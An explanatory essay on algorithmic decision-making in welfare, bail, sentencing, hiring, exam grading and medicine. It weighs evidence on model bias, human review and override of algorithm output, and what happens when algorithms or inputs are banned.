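Software is easier to test for bias than people are, but only if its owner allows the testing. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias. Even Amsterdam couldn't exactly reproduce its earlier results. Still, a regulator will usually find more evidence about the model's bias than about the bias of the people who would replace it, and shouldn't assume those people are unbiased because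 the figures are missing.

### How human bias enters a model

A model trained to imitate caseworkers' decisions will learn their prejudices along with their skill. If caseworkers treat unclear paperwork as suspicious when the applicant isn't Dutch but as an honest mistake when the applicant is, the model will learn to associate non-Dutch applicants with suspicion, even if nationality isn't one of its inputs.

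Amsterdam's results are puzzling on this account, since the caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often and the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people more often. One possible explanation is that bias in choosing whom to investigate can reverse when a model is trained on the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications in each group have problems. Caseworkers investigate 100 Dutch applicants, often on weak grounds, and 60 non-Dutch applicants. They find 40 problems in each group, so they have needlessly investigated 60 Dutch people and 20 non-Dutch people. But 40 per cent of the Dutch investigations found problems, compared with 67 per cent of the non-Dutch ones, so a model trained on these records will rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam.

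Human decisions can also affect a model through its inputs. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) found that Black defendants in New York were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Biased policing could produce that pattern. A model that treats convictions as a sign of risk then gives Black defendants higher scores. A conventional model with 12 common inputs gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants who would behave the same way.

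Correcting each input removed the gap. If Black defendants have 0.4 more convictions on average than white defendants who would behave the same way, the method subtracts 0.4 from each Black defendant's count before calculating the score. The corrected model's mean squared error was 12.1 per cent lower than the conventional model's. That improvement came from accounting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, while the fairness correction reduced accuracy very little.

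The correction requires knowing each defendant's race, and the researchers say its legal status in the United States is unclear. A restriction that forbids race as an input would rule out the correction and could leave the disparity in place. Similarly, racial gaps in hiring widened after some laws hid criminal records from employers.

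## Requiring a human to review or override AI output

Instead of banning an AI system, lawmakers can require a person to approve its decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms, 20 of which restrict decisions made solely by machine. How required approval affects errors depends on what the reviewers do.

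### Three ways to decide

In the invented benefits office, the model flags 1,000 claims, of which 700 are correct and 300 are wrong, and misses another 200 wrong claims. Suppose caseworkers must now approve each flag before an investigation opens. Careful reviewers reject 400 of the 700 mistaken flags and 60 of the 300 justified ones. Tired reviewers reject 5 per cent of each kind.

| | Correct claims investigated | Wrong claims missed | All errors |
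|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 450 | 350 | 800 |
| Model alone | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| Model with careful reviewers | 300 | 260 | 560 |
| Model with tired reviewers | 665 | 215 | 880 |

Careful review does better than either the model or the caseworkers alone. When the reviewers are tired, review costs nearly as much in salaries but removes only 20 of the model's 900 errors. Neither kind of review can reduce the 200 missed claims, because the reviewers see only what the model flags.

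A regulator can judge a sign-off rule by comparing the model under human review with the model alone. If people already review the model's output and the regulator is considering a ban, the comparison is between the reviewed model and caseworkers working without it. A study that makes only one of these comparisons can't settle the other question.

If all errors count equally, a reviewer improves on an AI system only when

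(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*

where *a* is the share of cases the system gets right, *c* is the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the reviewer overturns 5 per cent of its right answers, she has to catch more than 45 per cent of its mistakes. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, overturning just 1 per cent of its right answers means that she has to catch more than 99 per cent of its mistakes.

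### Hiding the recommendation at random

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) compared all three ways of deciding in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges use the Public Safety Assessment. At a first hearing, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires cash bail. The tool uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In the trial, the judge saw the tool's output in only a random half of cases.

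Random assignment gets around part of the selective labels problem. Suppose the judge decides 100 cases each way, with these invented results:

| | Released on a signature | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Given cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the recommendation | 75 | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| With the recommendation | 75 | 13 | 62 | 25 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. But people were assigned to the two groups at random, so both should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. If two more of them were released on a signature in the second group, two fewer had to post bail needlessly. The recommendation therefore prevented four errors per 100 cases, two of each kind, though the total number of errors is unknown.

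In the real trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge's overall error rate was about the same with and without the recommendation. Seeing it did have some influence. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's advice in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24 per cent when the judge had, according to counts in an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024). But the judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, while the tool recommended it in 36 per cent.

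No court let the tool decide alone, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case. Among cases decided without the tool's output, the judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. The tool would have imposed bail needlessly on each of them who was not rearrested. In another 89 cases, the judge required bail and the tool would not have. The researchers could not observe what would have happened if those people had been released, so they could only calculate a range for the tool's performance.

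That range was narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did. It is less clear whether the tool would have made more errors overall. The evidence favours the judge if one needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a rearrest. At lower ratios, it doesn't clearly favour either. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also recommended needless bail more often than the judge when given the same inputs as the tool, but it is far weaker than current models.

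The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the recommendation would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with high scores on all three risks, which would prevent about one error per 100 cases.

These are interim results from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. The judge who decided cases without the tool had also seen its output in other cases, and may have picked up its way of weighing a criminal record. That would make decisions in the two halves of the trial more alike and hide some of the tool's effect. A judge who had never used the tool, or had lost access to it years ago, might decide differently.

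### Judges who override an algorithm

When Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the benefits of an algorithm in New York, they assumed that the court would always follow it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines what happens when judges can overrule an algorithm, using bail decisions from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that judges jailed 12 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended jailing.

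A judge might override the algorithm because she thinks its risk score for a defendant is wrong, or because she wants to release more people in general. To isolate the first reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared her results with those of releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

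Some of those low-scoring people were in jail. The court assigned judges more or less at random within each shift, so the researchers could estimate what the jailed people would have done if released. They did this by extending a straight line through the judges' results, much as Arnold and colleagues had done. If the line gives 14 per cent misconduct when everyone in the low-scoring group goes free, that is the algorithm's rate, and a judge with the same overall release rate and 16 per cent misconduct has done two percentage points worse.

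Angelova and colleagues found in a 2023 working paper that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. They estimated that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

The comparison with random choice is the less certain of the two results. In a 2022 draft covering 37,855 cases and 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues report a standard error of 14 percentage points for it, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. They also estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if all had been released, compared with 15.9 per cent of those the judges did release. Since judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that only about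 9 per cent of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct. Either the judges jailed safer people than they released, or the straight line gives a poor estimate for defendants whom most judges would jail.

The 90 per cent figure has a smaller standard error, 6 points, but it also depends on extending the line. Without any assumptions about jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. In the 2023 version, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for the remaining defendants. The results were similar, which makes the finding more credible.

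### What the better judges knew

The best judges and the rest had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, though the best were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The best judges seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have.

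To test this, the researchers trained a new model to predict each group's release decisions from the recorded facts. The best judges did better than the model that imitated them, so they were probably making good use of facts outside the record. The other judges did worse than the model that imitated them, which suggests that the extra facts were making their decisions worse.

In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

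### Why both bail studies can be right

Dane County's judge imposed needless bail less often than an algorithm, while most judges in the other city did worse than an algorithm. Much of the conflict between these results could come from how the researchers set the algorithm's threshold.

| | Held | Held needlessly | Released and rearrested | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
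| Algorithm at its own threshold | 36 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Same algorithm, set to hold 25 | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 |

The algorithm is slightly better than the judge at ranking defendants by risk, but it makes more errors because its designers set it to hold too many people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm at its own threshold, while Angelova and colleagues adjusted the threshold to match each judge. The result from Angelova and colleagues supports limiting overrides only if the court also chooses a sensible release rate.

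The studies differ in other ways. The mid-Atlantic city tested its algorithm on recent local defendants, and the algorithm recommended jail in only 16 per cent of cases. Dane County's results concern cash bail and new crimes, whereas the mid-Atlantic study also counts missed court dates. The Dane County judge might also be one of the skilled minority of judges.

Angelova and colleagues had no group of judges working without the algorithm, so their study can't show whether banning it would have made decisions better or worse. It is evidence about letting judges overrule an algorithm they already have.

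### Scores, recommendations and blame

People using the same model can make different decisions depending on what the screen displays. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a policy change in Kentucky, where judges already received a risk level for each defendant. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation did not change.

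Albright compared decisions before and after the change, using high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation, to account for other trends. Decisions not to require money rose by about 50 per cent in low- and moderate-risk cases. The new policy also told judges to consider the risk levels, so some of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she estimated that the recommendation itself increased decisions not to require money by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the high-risk cut-off.

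She suggests that a recommendation makes a lenient decision safer for the judge, because whoever designed the recommendation takes some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* provides related evidence from judicial elections. Just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants, and they returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often didn't make the public noticeably safer.

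A reviewer who fears blame for departing from the algorithm may approve decisions she thinks are wrong. If an agency tests its model with only a score and then adds a coloured "investigate" label, it should test the model again.

### Deferring too much or too selectively

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert, though people could still defer too much to both.

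In the second experiment, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. This pattern is called *selective adherence*. If reviewers accept a model's warnings about migrants and dismiss its warnings about everyone else, a model with equal error rates for both groups can still lead to unequal decisions. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect that a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

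Reviewers sometimes catch errors in real work too. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-maltreatment hotline where a technical fault gave call workers wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, presumably because they noticed that it didn't fit what they had heard on the phone or read in the file.

Removing a sensitive input from a model can also backfire when a person makes the final decision. In a laboratory experiment, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, asked people to estimate how well others had done on a maths test. Everyone saw the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower than men, though the women had done better. The gap in ratings was no longer distinguishable from zero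 when the average was calculated separately for each sex. The combined average left participants' mistaken beliefs uncorrected, a problem that tests of the model alone would have missed.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which covered tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t* adds that combinations did best on creative tasks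 such as writing text, and that AI alone did better on decisions.

The pattern makes sense given the inequality for reviewers, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. But requiring a person and an AI together to beat the better of the two is a high standard. If the person is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI 90 per cent and the two together 85 per cent, the combination falls short. It would still be a large improvement over the person alone for a court that was never going to let the AI decide by itself.

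Berger and colleagues argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included groups that received this feedback.

The re-analysis compares the human-AI combination with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. Without feedback, the combination did worse by 0.17. With feedback, it did better by 0.12, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. The combination then did worse by 0.31 without feedback and better by 0.30 with it, though the estimate for the gain is imprecise. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people who never learn the outcome can't find out which explanations to distrust.

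None of the studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback. Those that offered feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks, so the evidence that feedback helps is only suggestive.

### Approving what a software agent does

Many software agents that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages can ask the user to approve an action first. Developers can easily count how often users approve, but the approval rate does not show how well users catch harmful actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and two users each approve 95 per cent. One user's 50 refusals include 8 of the harmful actions. The other user refuses 50 actions at random and will probably catch at most one harmful action.

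The share of harmful actions that users approve would be more informative. A developer could measure it by mixing staged harmful requests into a test environment, and could also test whether users review requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. A user asked to approve 1,000 actions may stop reading them. Showing the user only the 50 riskiest would leave time to check each one properly, but would catch harmful actions only if they are among those 50.

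### Whether oversight excuses bad systems

Green argues that most research finds people unable to do what oversight policies require of them. He adds that the policies also cause harm, because once a law treats human review as a safeguard, an agency can justify adopting an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the person who signs off. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a junior official who had little chance of preventing it.

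He would instead require the agency to justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

The main reply is that some reviewers improve on the AI output. A tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and racial fairness. In Dane County, the judge who saw the recommendations released 162 of the 335 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. Following the tool without review would have led to more needless bail.

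But the Dane County result also fits Green's proposal. The judge did about as well without the tool, so the county would have struggled to show that adopting it improved decisions. Human review can make a harsh algorithm less harmful even when decisions would be just as good without the algorithm.

### When review helps

In the benefits office, a caseworker who reads only the model's inputs and score has little basis for disagreeing with the score unless the model has made an obvious mistake. A caseworker who can phone the claimant may learn that a suspicious payment was a loan from her sister. The office should look for reviewers with access to relevant facts that the model lacks. It should also check that they use those facts well, because most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied had extra information too.

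If a careful review, including phone calls, takes 20 minutes, 1,000 flags need about 333 hours. An office that can spare only 100 hours could review 300 flags properly or give all 1,000 six minutes each. Reviewing 300 properly may prevent more errors if the office can tell which flags are doubtful, but it leaves 700 claimants without a review. If the law required a review of every flag, the office would have to hire more staff or settle for six minutes each.

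Reviewers also need the authority to override the AI's output. A caseworker who has to write a page of justification for each override, but nothing for an approval, has a reason to approve. The office could ask for a short explanation of both. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for a reasonable override that turns out badly, which would reduce the incentive Albright describes.

Finally, caseworkers need to find out whether their decisions were right. The office could investigate a random sample of the flags they rejected, although this would trouble some claimants whom a caseworker had cleared. The results would also help the office decide whose overrides to trust, once it had checked enough of each caseworker's overrides. Two hundred checks are usually enough to distinguish a caseworker whose overrides are right 60 per cent of the time from one who is guessing, but 50 are too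 few to do so reliably.

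## What people did when rules, algorithms or information were taken away

A regulator who removes a model, rather than keeping it under human review, has to predict how people will decide without it. There are few good measurements of what happens after an agency drops an AI system, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. More evidence comes from *natural experiments*, though none matches an AI ban exactly. In these, a court, government or hospital changed how people worked, and researchers compared their decisions before and after.

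| Change | Nearest AI restriction | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| US sentencing guidelines became advisory in 2005 | Letting officials depart from a model they used to follow | Judges could still see what the guidelines recommended |
| England withdrew its exam-grading algorithm in 2020 | Ban | Teachers had already chosen their grades |
| US states and cities limited employers' use of criminal and credit records | Forbidden input | People, rather than software, fill the gap |
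| Doctors performed colonoscopies without the AI they had been using | Suspension | In one study, they still used it on other days |

### Federal sentencing after Booker

In the 1970s, US federal judges had very few limits on the sentences they could impose, and similar offenders received very different ones. In 1984 Congress created a commission to write guidelines, which set a range of months for each case that judges normally had to stay within. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) describes a study that estimated the expected difference between two judges' sentences at 17 per cent just before the guidelines and 11 per cent in the years after.

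In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial and made them advisory. Two rulings in 2007 loosened them further. *Gall* barred appeal courts from presuming that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable, and *Kimbrough* let judges depart from the range when they disagreed with the commission's policy.

Many courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so Yang could measure how much a sentence depended on the judge. Before Booker, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer than an average judge would have. After the 2007 rulings, the difference was 5.3 months. The published version, Yang (2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also concludes that differences between judges doubled.

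These figures measure level noise, so the formula for mean squared error gives a rough estimate of how much error the judges' new freedom added. Noise squared rose from about 7 to 28, which adds as much error as a bias of 4.6 months. If the guidelines had been five months too harsh on average, and judges had corrected all of that, overall error would have fallen despite the extra inconsistency. But there is no agreed set of correct sentences to check this against. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75 per cent of federal trial judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 per cent preferred the mandatory one. Judges know the cases well, but they also have an interest in keeping their own powers.

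The effect on racial disparity is less certain. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found that Black defendants received two months more in prison than white defendants after Booker, a 4 per cent increase in average sentence length. The disparity was greater among judges appointed after the ruling. Yang suggests that judges who had worked under the mandatory guidelines kept following them out of habit. If so, the full effect of removing a rule may take years to appear. Caseworkers who lose a screening model could likewise keep looking for what it flagged until people who never used it replace them.

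*Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) found no evidence that racial disparity had increased since Booker. Starr and Rehavi argue that most earlier research started too late in the process, because it compared defendants who already faced similar charges or recommended sentences. Suppose police arrest a Black man and a white man for the same drug sale. The prosecutor charges the Black man with an offence that carries a ten-year minimum and the white man with a lesser one. The judge sentences the Black man to ten years and the white man to six. A comparison of people facing the same charges would miss this disparity. Starr and Rehavi followed cases from arrest to sentence, so they would count the full four-year difference.

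Prosecutors' choices matter a lot. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2015) found that Black defendants received sentences almost 10 per cent longer than those of comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charges explained most of the difference, especially charges with mandatory minimums.

Mandatory minimums can also create a racial gap when judges gain discretion, even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose the guidelines recommend ten years for everyone, and a ten-year minimum applies to 40 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants. Once the guidelines become advisory, judges take two years off every sentence not bound by the minimum. The average falls from ten years to 8.8 for Black defendants and 8.4 for white defendants. Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal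 Sentencing Guidelines*, found that disparity grew after the later rulings, but attributed the increase mainly to mandatory minimums. They also pointed out that judges can use discretion to offset disparities that prosecutors create.

Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Starr and Rehavi looked for a change immediately after Booker, while Yang's results suggest a slower one, as new judges arrived and prosecutors adapted. Yang found that prosecutors responded to Booker by charging Black defendants with binding mandatory minimums, and seemed to decide when to use minimums based on which judge had the case. The evidence that sentences became less consistent is much stronger than the evidence that judges' new discretion made sentences more racially unequal.

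Prosecutors' response also shows that studying only the people who gain discretion can miss part of the effect. In the benefits office, managers who thought caseworkers were too lenient without the model might order a check on every claim above a certain amount. The ban's effect would then depend on the managers as well as the caseworkers.

### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled GCSEs and A levels, the exams students in England take at 16 and 18. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked each school to estimate the grade each student would have achieved and to rank its students in each subject. It planned to standardise the results, partly because schools might grade generously. The education secretary had asked for a distribution of grades similar to that of previous years.

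Writing for the Economics Observatory, Steven Proud explains how the A-level algorithm worked. It took the grades that a school's students had achieved in a subject, usually over the previous three years, and adjusted them for the current students' GCSE results. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order that teachers had ranked their students, so for most students the teacher's ranking mattered more than the teacher's grade.

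In Proud's example, a school has 20 students in a subject. The algorithm allows A* for the top 1 per cent, at least an A for the top 25 per cent, at least a B for the top 45 per cent and at least a C for the top 65 per cent. It places each student at

(rank − 0.5) / number of students

so the top student is at 2.5 per cent and can't get an A*, however good she is. The ninth student is at 42.5 per cent and gets a B. The tenth, at 47.5 per cent, gets a C, even if the school thinks the two are equally good, because only the largest schools could submit ties. Since some earlier students at the school had failed, the bottom two fail as well, whatever grades their teachers gave them.

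The method also treated small classes differently. In classes of fewer than about five students, past results were too sparse to use, so students received their teachers' grades. Students in classes of five to 15 received grades based on both teachers' grades and past results. Teachers' grades were higher on average, which helped students in small classes, and private schools tend to have more small classes. Private schools also had the largest increase in the share of grades at A or above.

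When students received their results on 13 August, 39.1 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades and 2.2 per cent were higher. After five days of bad headlines, the government gave every student the higher of the two grades, which was usually the teacher's. If Ofqual had used teachers' A-level grades from the start, the share of A*s would have risen from 7.8 to 13.9 per cent, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.6 to 64.9 per cent.

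*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) compared the teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher at both GCSE and A level. Differences between groups of students hardly changed. Boys' usual advantage over girls at A level shrank slightly, and private schools gained slightly more than others, but student and school characteristics together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in A-level grades. The evaluation concludes that teachers introduced no substantial bias.

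That reassurance covers only differences from earlier years. If exams had always underrated a group and teachers underrated it by the same amount, the comparison would show no change. The comparison also doesn't show whether individual students got the right grades. According to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), the algorithm and the teachers agreed on 59 per cent of A-level entries. For the other 41 per cent, there was no exam result to show which grade was right. Students unhappy with their grades could take exams that autumn, but those who did were not typical and had had more time to study.

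Even the extra half grade is not clearly an error. If ten students would each get an A on a good day and a B on a bad one, a teacher who thinks they are all capable of an A may give ten As, where an exam might have given five. The teacher is describing what the students can do rather than predicting their results. But universities have limited places, so generous grades can leave some students without the place they earned. Some popular courses were already full when the government changed its mind.

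This generosity was predictable. Stratton and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which teachers' A-level predictions were also about half a grade too high. Teachers in 2020 also knew that Ofqual planned to standardise their grades, which may have encouraged some to grade generously. Caseworkers who expect a model to filter their decisions could behave similarly, so their decisions while the model is running may not reliably predict their decisions after a ban.

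### Employers who could no longer ask about convictions

When a rule forbids one source of information, people may rely on other evidence or on assumptions instead. This is called *signal substitution*. The best-known example involves "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking applicants to tick a box on the job application form if they have a criminal conviction. Employers can usually still check later in hiring. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, because a larger share of them have convictions.

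Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's ban-the-box law took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Among employers that asked about criminal records, applicants without a conviction were 63 per cent more likely to get a callback than those with one, so the laws removed information that employers cared about.

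Before companies removed the criminal-record box from their application forms, their white applicants received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants. Afterwards, they received 43 per cent more. Agan and Starr compared these companies with others that had never asked the question, to separate the law's effect from other trends. EconoFact adds that Black men with convictions gained a few callbacks, while Black men without convictions lost more.

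Accurate guesses about conviction rates would not have produced such a large gap. In Agan and Starr's 2016 draft, employers that asked about convictions called back 8.4 per cent of applicants with one and 13.6 per cent of those without. The draft also cites an estimate that 25 per cent of Black Americans and 6 per cent of others have a felony conviction. An employer who knew only those averages would call back about 12.3 per cent of Black applicants and 13.3 per cent of others, giving the others an 8 per cent advantage, or about 16 per cent when combined with the original 7. Conviction rates may be higher among young men applying for these jobs, but doubling both rates raises the combined advantage only to about 26 per cent. Agan and Starr also think the best explanation is that employers overestimated the racial difference in convictions.

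A callback doesn't always lead to a job, however, and later studies found little effect on employment. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) used survey data from 2004 to 2019 on men without a four-year degree. Between 2004 and 2014, the laws were associated with a fall of three to four percentage points in employment among young Black men, close to the result of an influential 2020 study by Doleac and Hansen. Between 2014 and 2019, they were associated with a rise of two points. Over the whole period, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

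The early fall came mostly from places where the law covered only state government jobs. Those jobs are too few to plausibly explain such a large effect, so Kaestner and Wang suspect it was spurious. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected mistakes in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws. After the corrections, one national survey still showed about the same harm, but a much larger one no longer showed any clear effect.

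The callback and employment results could both be right. If a law reduced Black applicants' callbacks by a fifth at a tenth of employers, they would lose 2 per cent of their callbacks overall, which they could make up by sending one extra application for every 50. Many employers also ignore the laws. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey around Minneapolis and St Paul in which 21 per cent of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016.

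Signal substitution could do more lasting harm in welfare than in hiring, because a welfare applicant has no other office to try. If a law hid claimants' fraud convictions, caseworkers who overestimate how often migrants commit fraud might rely on migrant status instead and investigate more innocent migrants. The callback experiment is stronger evidence about this danger than the employment surveys, because it measures how decision-makers treat individuals.

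### Who loses when a source of information disappears

Several US states have restricted employers' use of credit reports. Bartik and Nelson (2025) argue in *Deleting a Signal* that such bans typically harm the groups for whom the banned information is most precise compared with the alternatives. They estimate that the noise in interviews and other screening tools has a standard deviation about 60 per cent higher for Black job-seekers than for white ones. Losing the credit report therefore leaves employers knowing less about Black applicants.

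Suppose a Black and a white applicant each score 20 points above average in an interview, and their credit reports are equally impressive. True ability has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and so does the noise in credit reports. The noise in interviews has a standard deviation of 10 for white applicants and 16 for Black applicants. An employer who allows for this will estimate that each applicant is above average by

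20 × *r* / (*r* + 1/10²)

where *r* adds up 1/noise² for each source the employer can see.

| What the employer sees | White applicant | Black applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and credit report | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Interview only | 10.0 | 5.6 |

If the employer hires anyone it expects to be at least 8 points above average, both applicants get the job before the ban, but only the white applicant gets it afterwards. This can happen even if the employer doesn't believe that Black applicants are less able, because it trusts a good interview from them less. For a job that requires only below-average ability, the same uncertainty could help Black applicants, because a bad interview would also count for less.

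Bartik and Nelson found that the bans reduced Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points. Black workers who were hired were 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily, which makes sense if employers had become worse at matching them to jobs.

Bans on employer credit checks helped other people. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) studied unemployed people who had recently failed to meet essential expenses and so probably had poor credit. The bans raised the rate at which they found jobs by about 28 per cent. For someone with an average spell of unemployment, that meant starting work about seven weeks earlier and earning an extra $3,700. People in the group also kept their new jobs longer.

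The bans may just have moved jobs from other job-seekers to the financially distressed. Friedberg and colleagues found no significant effect on other job-seekers or on overall employment, but they couldn't rule out a small loss for the other job-seekers. The financially distressed made up about 28 per cent of the unemployed in their data. If both groups started with the same chance of finding work, an 11 per cent fall in the others' chance would cancel the gain.

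These results are compatible with Bartik and Nelson's, because removing credit information takes away evidence that helps Black applicants with good credit and evidence that hurts applicants of any race with bad credit. The two studies also used different surveys, and the one Friedberg and colleagues used had too few Black job-seekers in the relevant states to test the racial effect well.

A regulator who forbids an input to an AI system can ask what other evidence each group has. If a benefits model may no longer use employers' pay records, an office worker with one steady salary can prove her income with a few payslips, but a man with five casual jobs may have no other clear proof. The rule could therefore hurt him most, even if it was meant to protect people like him from suspicion.

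### Doctors after working with AI

People who have relied on an AI system may make worse decisions without it than they did before they started using it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without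 it. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. If the patients were comparable, the case for a ban depends on which of the doctors' unaided rates the regulator uses for comparison. Removing the AI would mean about three fewer patients in every 100 with a detected adenoma if the doctors stayed at their current unaided rate of 22.4 per cent, but about three more if they returned to their old rate of 28.4 per cent. A ban could lower detection at first and raise it later if the doctors gradually recovered their skill.

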